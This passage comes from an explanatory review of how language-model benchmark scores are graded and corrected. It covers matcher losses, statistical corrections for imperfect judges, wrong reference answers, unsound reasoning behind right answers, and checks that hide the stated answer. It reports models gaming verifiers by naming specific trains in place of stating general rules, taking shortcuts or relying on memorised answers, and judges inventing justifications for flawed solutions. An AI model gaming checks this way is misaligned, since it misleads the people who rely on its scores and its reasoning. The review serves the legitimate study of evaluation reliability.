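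| Model | Tests | Lost in extraction | Lost in matching | Total loss | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 | 30.4 | down 13.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | mathematics | 0.8 | 4.6 | 5.4 | up 4.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 | 23.8 | down 17.6 |
| Qwen-3 4B | multiple choice | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | up 3.5 |
| Gemma-3 4B | multiple choice | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | up 6.2 |
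| Gemma-3 4B | reading | 0.0 | 30.8 | 30.8 | down 1.5 |

Llama-3 70B lost points in mathematics because it often left out the line the prompt required. The patterns matched no answer in 92.1 percent of its outputs on MATH, which lowered its score there by 73.1 points. On ASDiv, a set of simple word problems, they matched no answer in 6.7 percent of its outputs, and its score fell by 11.4 points. The much smaller Llama-3 8B followed the format more often and moved up the ranking.

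Qwen-3 32B nearly always wrote the line, but often didn't give its answer as the bare letter that the matcher required. It lost 38.6 points on GPQA and fell 26 places. Someone comparing the two Qwen models by pattern score could easily have underestimated how much the larger one gained from its size.

A model can lose many points and barely move in the ranking. Gemma-3 4B lost 30.8 points on reading tests but fell only 1.5 places, because most other models lost a similar amount. On multiple-choice tests its score hardly changed, but it rose six places because other models' scores fell.

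Nemotron's own mistakes can't account for losses of 20 or 30 points unless they were heavily concentrated in a few models, which the human check makes unlikely. They could account for some of the small differences. The size of the losses also depends on these particular patterns, especially the strict rule for option letters.

### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows a grader's recall and specificity can solve the equation for true accuracy:

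true accuracy = (observed accuracy + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the invented grader, it gives (0.66 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.70. For models A and B, where the grader's specificity is perfect, the correction divides each model's score by the grader's recall on that model and recovers the true scores of 80 and 85 percent.

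In practice, recall and specificity are themselves estimates from a sample that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Let O be the observed accuracy on n outputs and T the corrected accuracy. Let r be the recall, estimated from m₁ correct answers, and s the specificity, estimated from m₀ wrong ones. The variance of T is approximately

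[O(1 − O)/n + T² × r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − T)² × s(1 − s)/m₀] / (r + s − 1)²

The interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of T, with slight adjustments for small samples. The first term reflects the limited number of test outputs, and the other two the limited number of human labels. Dividing by (r + s − 1)² magnifies all three if the grader is poor.

Suppose the invented grader accepts 660 of 1,000 outputs, and we estimate its error rates from the 100 labelled verdicts. The corrected accuracy is 70 percent, with an interval from 61 to 79 percent. An interval that ignored the grader's errors would run from 63 to 69 percent and miss the true value. About four fifths of the variance in the corrected accuracy comes from the human labels, so running the grader on more outputs would hardly narrow the interval.

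The evaluator could also have ignored the grader and averaged the 100 human verdicts. If those came from a random sample of the same test, the result would be 70 percent, plus or minus nine points. This is almost exactly as precise as the estimate that uses the grader, so this grader adds very little. A grader with recall and specificity of 0.98 would reduce the uncertainty to about five points.

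Lee and colleagues work out when a grader's corrected score is more precise than human labels alone. If recall and specificity are equal and the supply of test outputs is unlimited, both must be above about 0.85 for this to be possible. When both are 0.95, the corrected score is more precise for any true accuracy between about 6 and 94 percent. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where the judge has to predict which of two replies a person will prefer. Comparing an answer with a reference is easier, and several graders in the previous section do it well enough.

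Statisticians have also developed a method called *prediction-powered inference*, which starts from the human labels and uses the grader to refine them:

corrected accuracy = human accuracy on the sample + λ × (grader's score on all outputs − grader's score on the sample)

If the grader gives the full test a higher score than the sample, the sample was probably a little too hard, and the formula raises the estimate. The version called PPI++ uses the data to set the weight λ. If the grader is useless, λ approaches zero, leaving only the human average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found in simulations that this was a large advantage with weak judges. When recall and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan and Gladen's correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

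The older correction is more robust than prediction-powered inference in another respect. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the labelled sample is easier or harder than the test, provided the grader's recall and specificity are the same on both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in this case.

Despite that robustness, measuring a grader's error rates once and applying them to every model can leave the models in the wrong order. If an average recall of 0.92 is used for both models A and B, their corrected scores are 85.2 and 79.5 percent. They are still in the wrong order, and the gap between them has grown from 5.3 to 5.8 points.

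*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case in real data. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead, in points, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
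| Rogan and Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan and Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made a wrong result much worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. The judge was very poor here. Its recall and specificity added up to 1.38 on Qwen's answers and only 1.09 on Gemma's, when chance alone would give 1. No correction could help much with a judge this poor, and even PPI++ overestimated Gemma's lead.

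In mathematics the judge was better, and chance could explain the difference between its error rates for the two models. The models were almost tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends estimating recall and specificity separately for each model and publishing both with their intervals. A shared sample then saves much less labeling work, because people have to label outputs from every model before anyone can know whether sharing was safe.

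### When the reference answer is wrong

None of these corrections will detect a wrong reference answer if the annotators only checked whether the model's answer matched it. The grader's measured recall could then be perfect even though the model's score was too low.

Wrong references matter most for strong models, because they may account for most of those models' recorded failures. Suppose that 5 percent of a benchmark's references are wrong and that no model gives the same wrong answers. A model that can solve 60 percent of the problems scores 57 percent, and about 7 percent of its recorded failures are correct answers. A model that can solve 98 percent scores 93.1 percent, and 71 percent of its recorded failures are correct answers.

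*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with problems and solutions contributed by specialists. To avoid relying on a judge, the researchers rewrote questions with symbolic answers to have numerical ones. For example, one problem asked for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light in a solid. The researchers added values for the particle's mass and speed so that a program could check the result.

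This made matching easier, but the reference answers still had to be correct. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made errors on several problems. When the researchers consulted the contributors, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions, and in each case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. Astra's final score with web search was 49 out of 50. Each wrong reference answer would have lowered that score by two percentage points.

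An automated analysis after the final runs also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one number could be right. The researchers changed the answer key to allow for the conventions the models had used. The one problem that Astra failed asks for a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt".

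Rechecking the answers that a strong model gets "wrong" is an efficient way to find bad references, since experts have to look at only a few problems. But it misses cases where the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the solution, because the grader marks those answers correct and nobody has a reason to recheck them. Checking a random sample of the accepted answers as well would give some idea of how often this happens.

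## Right answers with unsound reasoning

In the invented calculator solution described earlier, two mistakes cancelled out, so even a perfect grader would have accepted the answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from a small Qwen model. Each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the problem is to find where it started.

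Undoing one round means undoing all three steps in reverse order. The model undid the steps correctly but counted each one as a whole round.

| Step undone | Point | Where the model thought it was | Where it really was |
|---|---|---|---|
| reflection in the y-axis | (7, −1) | after round 5 | partway through round 6 |
| shift | (7, −3) | after round 4 | partway through round 6 |
| reflection in the x-axis | (7, 3) | after round 3 | after round 5 |
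| reflection in the y-axis | (−7, 3) | after round 2 | partway through round 5 |
| shift | (−7, 1) | after round 1 | partway through round 5 |
| reflection in the x-axis | (−7, −1) | at the start | after round 4 |

The model undid two rounds instead of six, but its answer was still right because two rounds of this process return any point to where it started. If the last step had been a shift to the right instead of a reflection, the same method would have given a wrong answer.

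A model can also reach the right answer by guessing. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) describes a model asked to find all functions for which f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). The model tries a few simple forms, finds that f(x) = kx works, and gives that as its answer. The answer is right, but the model doesn't prove that no other function works, which is the hard part of the problem.

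Many papers call such solutions "false positives". They differ from a matcher's false acceptances, because the final answer really is correct.

### Multiplying accuracy by soundness

The share of problems that a model solves soundly is a product:

share solved soundly = final-answer accuracy × share of right answers with sound reasoning

Mahdavi and colleagues measured both factors on all 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, from 2009 to 2023. They used five models from late 2024 and early 2025. Seven evaluators read the solutions, and each was a former national-level olympiad medallist or had a relevant doctorate, completed or in progress. A solution counted as correct only if it dealt with every part of the problem and contained no significant errors. One that left out a crucial step was at best "partially correct".

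On the problems that ask for a definite final answer, OpenAI's o3-mini got 48.3 percent of the answers right, and 14.3 percent of those right answers came with a correct solution. It therefore solved about 7 percent of these problems soundly (0.483 × 0.143). DeepSeek R1 had the highest answer accuracy, 63.2 percent, but none of its right answers came with a correct solution.

These percentages probably rest on few problems. The smallest counts that fit o3-mini's figures are 14 right answers to 29 problems, with two sound solutions. That is enough to show a large gap between answers and solutions, but not to rank o3-mini above DeepSeek. The size of the gap also depends on the grading rule. The evaluators would fail the solution that stops at f(x) = kx, even though nothing in it is false. That is fair for olympiad problems, where the proof is the main task, but much stricter than most benchmarks.

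### Why repeated attempts make it worse

Researchers sometimes let a model attempt each problem N times and count the problem as solved if any attempt reaches the right answer. This measure, *pass@N*, is meant to show what a model could do with a perfect way of choosing among its attempts, but it also gives the model N chances to reach the right answer by luck.

Suppose an attempt produces a sound solution with probability p and an unsound one with the right answer with probability u. If the attempts are independent, the chances of being counted as solving the problem are

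answers only: 1 − (1 − p − u)ᴺ

sound solutions only: 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model can't solve a problem soundly, so p is 0, but 2 percent of its attempts still end on the right number, a single attempt has a 2 percent chance of earning credit. With 256 attempts, the chance that at least one earns credit is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or more than 99 percent.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked for unsound reasoning behind right answers that Llama and Qwen-Math models gave on three sets of competition problems. Their annotators looked for four faults: missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. They could ignore small errors that did not affect the answer. One Llama solution had seven headed steps that described what to calculate without calculating anything, followed by the correct answer,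 245.

The researchers compared pass@N with *best-of-N*, which counts only the attempt that a scoring model picks. Pass@N was far higher when a program checked the answers, but the gap was much smaller when people checked the solutions. Unsound solutions were more common on harder problems. The study didn't include models that reason at length, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for them.

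Mang and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, solved about 58 percent of the problems by final answer but only 26.7 percent when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to find the reasoning sound. On 859 right answers that people had also read, Gemini wrongly flagged 93 of the 555 sound solutions and missed 9 of the 304 unsound ones. The wrong flags probably have little effect on the score, because with so many attempts, a model that can solve a problem usually produces another sound solution. But more attempts also give unsound solutions more chances to pass, so even 26.7 percent may be too high.

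### Miracle steps

The people who made those 859 labels also found unsound reasoning behind 35 percent of the right answers from two versions of this small model. The share ranged from 14 percent on MATH-500 to 53 percent on the harder OlympiadBench.

Mang and colleagues sorted the faults of one version into six types. The most common, with 34 of 131 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Other types included numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get the correct value, ¼, and generalising from a few cases.

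In a *miracle step*, the solution gets stuck and then the right expression appears with no derivation. The researchers suspected that the model already had access to the answer, so they made it answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable replies. The correct answer was among them for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of the problems with other faults. This fits the idea that the model had memorised some answers in training, though the researchers acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

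They then gave 32 questions to four leading models of 2025, and annotators read every solution.

| Model | Right answers | Of these, unsound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 26 | 11 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 |

These rates don't apply to questions in general, because the researchers chose 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with unsound reasoning. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because the model wrote so little that annotators sometimes couldn't tell whether it had skipped a step or just hadn't written it down.

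Some of the faults were subtle. On one question about two rectangles with four corners on a single line, none of the models covered the case where the corners lie in a different order. A teacher might take off a mark for that and still say the student understood the problem.

### Has the problem shrunk?

Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested newer models and reached very different figures, mainly because they counted different things.

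In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. Each model answered every question in numbered steps. Physicists read 174 of the 237 solutions, two language models debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing who had proposed which label. A step counted as an error if it made a false claim, but not if it merely left out a proof.

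Of the 237 final answers, 154 were right, but 24 of those came from solutions that contained a false step. In eight of these, the error was in an approach that the model later repaired or was only exploring. In seven it was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a slip too small to change the result. Only the remaining two lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of them, the model had to count how many values in a certain series lie below 14, and it wrongly concluded that the values come in identical pairs. The two values it took to be equal are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so its count was right.

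The product defined above therefore depends heavily on the rule for what makes a solution unsound. Final-answer accuracy was 65.0 percent. The models solved 54.9 percent of the questions soundly if any false step makes a solution unsound, and 64.1 percent if only a missing argument does. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of how the steps in reasoning traces depend on one another, also found that models don't use most of their erroneous steps to derive the final answer.

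Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts instead. A solution fails their test if, at an essential step, it guesses, searches for or recalls an answer instead of doing the reasoning the question is meant to test, and doesn't establish that the answer is right. A panel of three judges applied this test to 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The table gives percentages for five of the eleven models.

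| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Right answers that used a shortcut | Right without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.5 has the most right answers but falls behind Kimi K3 and Gemini when solutions flagged as shortcuts are excluded. Gemini's low shortcut rate is partly due to the method. Flagging a solution normally took two votes from a panel of three judges, but Gemini was on the panel and could not judge its own solutions, so both remaining judges had to agree.

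The panel also made many errors. On 293 solutions labelled by specialists, it caught 61 percent of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 40 shortcuts and raised only 32 false alarms. But 35 percent of the solutions in that sample used shortcuts. At the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses whenever the true share was below about 30 percent. Rogan and Gladen's correction, described in the previous section, would cut GPT-5.5's rate from 21 percent to about 9 percent. It would make Gemini's rate negative, which shows that the error rates from the labelled sample don't apply to every model. The rates for individual models are therefore rough and could be too high or too low.

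The comparison between easy and hard problems is more convincing. The panel found shortcuts in 2.2 percent of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3 percent of those to competition problems and 37.4 percent of those to HLE problems. Differences between subjects and answer formats may explain some of the rise, but a panel that flagged solutions indiscriminately would have flagged more solutions to the easy problems.

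Ren and colleagues also compared successive versions within each model family, using one outside judge per family. Shortcuts became less common with every version from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro. In the Claude Opus family, shortcuts declined up to version 4.7 and then rose in 4.8.

Models probably reach right answers through unsound reasoning less often than they used to, at least on problems of a given difficulty. The strongest model did best on Mang and colleagues' questions, and almost every right answer in the physics study had a valid argument behind it. The physics study's two failures in 154 aren't comparable to the 86 to 100 percent in *Brains vs. Bytes*, because the physics study didn't count missing proofs as errors. But benchmarks keep getting harder, which brings the problem back.

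### Judges that read the steps

Researchers increasingly have judges check the reasoning as well as the answer. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) prints a typical prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 receives the problem, a reference solution with its answer, and the solution to check, split into numbered steps. It must return the number of the earliest step with an error, or −1 if there is none, and a one-sentence explanation. Under the prompt's rules, valid methods that differ from the reference do not count as errors, nor do steps that follow correctly from an earlier wrong result.

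Other judges award points. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point marking scheme for each problem, with points for steps such as checking that an operation is allowed, and trained a smaller model to apply it. Judges of olympiad proofs usually give 0 to 7 points, as the contests do.

In early 2025, model judges could barely tell correct solutions to hard mathematics problems from fallacious ones. When Mahdavi and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 to check olympiad solutions, it accepted 48 percent of the correct ones and 43 percent of the fallacious ones. Judges have improved greatly since then, but in most comparisons they still agree with experts less than experts agree with one another.

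Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions, giving the same mark 58 percent of the time and marks within a point of each other 85 percent of the time. Their weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts that closely. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found a wider gap on solutions written by people. Human graders agreed on the mark for 82 percent of them, but no model judge matched the expert mark on more than 38 percent.

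Deciding between pass and fail is easier than choosing a mark. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) concludes that a judge with a reference solution doesn't have to be a strong model to make pass/fail decisions. That result may not help with unsound solutions to ordinary benchmark questions, because these questions often come with a reference answer but no worked solution.

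A reference answer alone can do harm, but it helped on average when Yeadon and colleagues asked eight judges to find the first false step in physics solutions. The study measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of flawed solutions a judge flags and the share of clean ones it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. Without the answer, the judges scored from 0.53 to 0.84, and Claude Fable 5 did best. With the answer, their average score rose from 0.64 to 0.80.

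Almost all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where a judge can tell that something is wrong without reading any of the steps. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the judges caught about 52 percent without the reference and 44 percent with it. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign that the reference helped. A program that only compared final answers would have caught none of these 24, yet its balanced accuracy on the whole test would have been 0.89, higher than that of any judge working without the reference.

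The researchers then gave the judges false reference answers presented as "known correct". When the false reference matched a flawed solution's wrong answer, the share of flawed solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference. Fable 5 flagged 83 percent of these solutions with no reference and 19 percent with the matching false one. When a false reference contradicted a clean solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points. In most of the new flags, the judges blamed a particular step in the middle of the reasoning. This matters because benchmarks contain wrong references. Yeadon and colleagues found 16 among the 99 questions they examined closely.

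A judge that can solve the problem itself can make this kind of mistake even without a reference answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged correct solutions to school and competition problems but left the answers valid. They shuffled or deleted steps, removed a premise from the question, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Claude Fable 5 recognised 83.4 percent of the damaged solutions as flawed and GPT-5 only 51.6 percent, although each of the nine models tested could solve at least 94.7 percent of the original problems.

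One circular solution relied on a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" that supposedly required Jeff to have 20 toy trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with an equation it didn't contain. When the researchers examined the judges' own reasoning, they often found that the judge had worked out the answer, checked that the solution's answer matched, and then overlooked the flaw or invented a justification for it.

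People without special training spotted 74.5 percent of the flaws, though they saw only the easier school problems. They did little better than chance on missing steps, which were also the hardest fault for the models. Readers can reasonably disagree about how much a solution may leave out, so some of these "errors" may reflect different standards.

People also often disagree about where reasoning goes wrong. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on which step contained the first error. A judge that names a different step from the expert may therefore still have found a real error.

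Judges are more useful for comparing groups of solutions than for deciding that a single one is unsound. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models found an average of 0.17 fatal defects per solution when NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super had the right answer to an AIME 2026 problem, and 2.31 when it had the wrong one. The panel's defect counts were clearly related to quality. But when unsound solutions are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. Fable 5 flagged about 4 percent of the clean physics solutions. A judge with that false-alarm rate, looking for the two right answers that lacked a valid argument, would also flag about six that had one.

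### Checking the answer on an equivalent task

Some shortcuts can be detected without reading the trace. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains and has to write a rule that explains which ones travel east. In a tiny version, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can also write "train0 goes east", which sorts the examples correctly but doesn't explain why train0 goes east.

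An ordinary grader runs the rule on the trains in the puzzle and accepts both answers. Helff and colleagues added a second check that runs the model's original rule on an equivalent puzzle, in which train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and the colours stay the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the one about train0 fails because no train has that name any more.

Each of the four levels of difficulty had 250 puzzles. The next table gives the percentage of the hardest puzzles that each model solved under each check. The ordinary score here is the published accuracy on renamed puzzles plus the share of puzzles whose answers passed only the ordinary check.

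| Model | Ordinary check | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 68 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-5 nano | 77 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 |

The smallest GPT-5 model would have ranked first under the ordinary check, but nearly all its accepted answers listed trains instead of stating a general rule. Some shortcuts were harder to spot by eye. In one, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule but named particular cars from the puzzle.

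This test gives a clear result, needs no judge, and works on models whose reasoning is hidden. But it detects only answers that depend on the names. A wrong rule about colours that fits every example would pass both checks. The answer must also be something a program can apply to a new case, such as a rule or code. If the answer is (−7, −1), an evaluator must ask the model a changed version of the question, which tests whether the model can solve similar problems but not whether its original solution was sound. Helff and colleagues used only train puzzles, so it is unclear how common such shortcuts are elsewhere.

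### When only the answer matters

One reply is that people often need an answer and don't care how the model found it. One of Ren and colleagues' own examples supports this view. The question gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied groups of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the question was meant to test number theory. But anyone can check the answer by multiplying the six primes, and a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so someone who just wants the factors can be certain of them whatever method the model used.

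Final answers are also enough to predict how often a model will be right. If a model gets 5 of its 80 points through lucky methods on one random sample of questions, it should get about as many that way on another.

The reply fails when new questions lack the coincidences that made the old ones easy. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors, found that two types of question accounted for 71 percent of the cases in which school students reached the right answer through a misconception. In one of its examples, (−8) − (−5), a student who thinks "8 minus 5 is 3, it's negative so −3" is right without understanding double negatives. In 2y = 24, by contrast, the usual misunderstandings don't lead to 12. Benchmark writers can make final answers more informative by choosing numbers for which common mistakes give a different result.

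Checking the final answer is also not enough when people will use the solution itself, such as a proof, a lesson or an engineering calculation that a colleague has to adapt. Someone who asks a model a new question usually has no reference answer, so the written reasoning may be the only thing they can check before deciding whether to believe the model's answer.

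## Hiding the stated answer and asking what the reasoning implies

A program that compares only final answers misses contradictions between the reasoning and the answer, as in the figurine output, where the reasoning supported Europe but the answer was Africa. People can miss them too, because a reader who already knows the answer may find support for it in the reasoning. Some researchers therefore hide the answer before anyone reads the reasoning.

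### How the check works

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, used this check on multiple-choice questions. It has four steps:

1. Delete the final answer from the output and keep the reasoning trace.
2. Give the trace to a reader, who may be a person or a judge model, along with the question and the options.
3. Ask which option the reasoning supports, and allow "inconclusive" as a reply.
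4. Compare the reader's choice with the answer the model gave.

A trace counts as consistent if the answer it implies matches the stated answer. The *trace inconsistency rate* is the share of outputs that fail this check, including those with inconclusive traces.

In one inconclusive case, Llama 3.3 70B had to say, in Korean, what fraction of the world's population lived in poorer countries in 1997. It noted that India and China have many people, suggested 40 or 55 percent, and wrote that it needed more data. The judge found no clear conclusion, which seems right, since any letter the model then gave was a guess. But in the rate, an admitted guess counts the same as an answer that contradicts the reasoning.

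The trace and the final answer can each match the reference or not, which gives four cases. The table shows them for the figurine question, where the correct answer is Europe.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trace points to the right answer | argues for Europe, answers Europe | argues for Europe, answers Africa |
| Trace points to a wrong answer | argues for Africa, answers Europe | argues for Africa, answers Africa |

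When a question has more than two options, an output can also argue for one wrong answer and state another, for example by arguing for Africa and answering Asia. The inconsistency rate therefore has to come from comparing the trace with the answer directly. Unsound reasoning can still pass this check, as the calculator solution with two cancelling mistakes would.

### When the trace gives its answer away

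Deleting the last line of a trace may not hide the answer. Suppose a trace argues for option B, that most figurines come from Africa, but then adds "so the answer is A" and ends with "Answer: A". A reader who doesn't see the last line can still see the earlier remark and pick A. The output then passes because the check has only compared two statements of the answer, which makes inconsistency look rarer than it is.

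Nearly all long traces seem to leak the answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took about 63,500 traces that ended on the right answer, from 12 open models, and looked for where each trace first stated it.

| Test | Traces that state the answer | Median position of the first statement | Stated in the first half |
|---|---|---|---|
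| MATH | 83.9% | 87% of the way through | 15.6% |
| GPQA | 97.9% | 88% | 12.6% |
| LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 98.1% | 89% | 10.2% |

A judge model flagged the statements on GPQA and LSAT. On 105 sentences that the researchers labelled by hand, about a third of those it flagged did not commit to an answer, and it missed a quarter of the sentences that did. A single false flag early in a trace can make the first statement appear to come earlier than it really does, so the last column is probably somewhat too high. The main finding is still plausible, since a model that works through a problem usually reaches its conclusion before it writes the final line.

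*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) detects leaks on AIME problems more simply, by searching the whole trace for the reference answer as a standalone number. This would also flag a number that only appeared in an intermediate step. For logic puzzles whose answer is a completed grid, a judge tracks which cells the trace has filled in correctly, because a trace can reveal part of an answer. Both studies searched only for correct answers, but a masking check has to find whatever answer the model gave, including a wrong one.

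In *MedAD-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the trace from leaking the stated answer to the judges. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about medical images. A rule-based filter deleted explicit restatements of the chosen option from the trace, and the researchers instructed the judges to ignore any that remained. The judges saw the question and the options but not the image, so they couldn't use it to work out the answer. They could also reply "insufficient". Three judges from different model families voted, and the researchers counted a trace as inconsistent if the panel found it insufficient or all three judges disagreed.

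Pairs of judges agreed on about 90 percent of 1,000 outputs, though this compares the judges only with one another. On the main test, the general-purpose models were consistent in 92 to 97 percent of outputs, while three of the four specialised medical models scored between 31 and 39 percent. Traces too thin to support any option also fail, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning pointed to another option.

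The published figures are also hard to reconcile. A fifth of the individual verdicts on those 1,000 outputs were "insufficient". Given how often the judges agreed, the panel must have failed at least 167 of the traces, or about 17 percent, for that reason. But the four models that wrote them were 93 to 94 percent consistent on the test, so at most 7 percent of their traces should have failed. The 1,000 outputs may have been unusual. Until someone explains the difference, the exact percentages deserve little weight.

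### Letting a model finish the reasoning

A related method suits questions without answer options. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, wanted realistic examples of school students' mistakes for testing AI tutors. They took flawed solutions to arithmetic problems, hid the final answer, and prompted a model to continue the work, following the existing logic without correcting any mistakes. They counted a trace as consistent with the student's wrong answer if the model reached that answer.

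The table shows the outcomes for four models as percentages of cases. The first three received only a prompt, while the researchers trained the fourth, a small Llama model, for the task.

| Model | Student's wrong answer | Correct answer | Some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 34.4 | 25.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 50.6 | 20.3 | 29.1 |
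| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 70.2 | 4.6 | 25.2 |

Opus usually corrected the mistake despite its instructions, and five worked examples in the prompt raised the share of its answers that matched the students' to only 25.7 percent. The trained Llama model did much better, but it may have learned which wrong answers are typical. Giving it the problems without the students' work would show how much it relies on that work.

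The researchers then used the trained model to filter 26,584 flawed solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4. It reached the intended wrong answer from only 42.9 percent of them, although a judge had given 67.3 percent the highest mark for realism. Some of the rejections were probably mistakes, because the model also failed to reach the students' answers in 30 percent of the original cases.

Others were deserved. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, gets five more from her husband, uses three and has 12 left, so the package held 10. Asked to explain the wrong answer 4, Claude Sonnet 4 solved the equation correctly, got 10, then subtracted 6 for no good reason. The result of the check depends on where the researcher cuts this trace, because a reader will say 4 if "10 − 6" is left in and 10 if only the equation is. In arithmetic the last step often is the answer, so there may be no way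 to hide the answer without also hiding part of the reasoning.

Opus's repairs point to a general problem with masking. A reader that can solve the question may report its own answer instead of the one the trace supports. Right answers will then tend to look supported and wrong answers unsupported, regardless of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues could reduce this risk by hiding the image, but that isn't possible with a text-only question.

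*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) gave its judge only the trace and a list of valid letters, without the question. The judge couldn't solve the problem itself, but it also couldn't match "Europe" to option A unless the trace did. Such a judge can do little more than find the letter the trace names, so it depends on that letter being left in the trace.

### Six languages

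Ovalle and colleagues applied the check to about 65,000 outputs on translated MMLU questions, mostly about history, geography and society. They tested five models and counted Qwen3-32B twice, with and without extended reasoning. A translation model turned every non-English output into English. Llama 4 Scout, one of the models under test, then read the traces as the judge.

The table gives trace inconsistency rates in percent, from the lowest model to the highest.

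| Language | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9–3.1 | 0.6–2.0 | 3.4–12.9 |
| Spanish | 1.7–4.2 | 0.7–2.4 | 8.1–17.1 |
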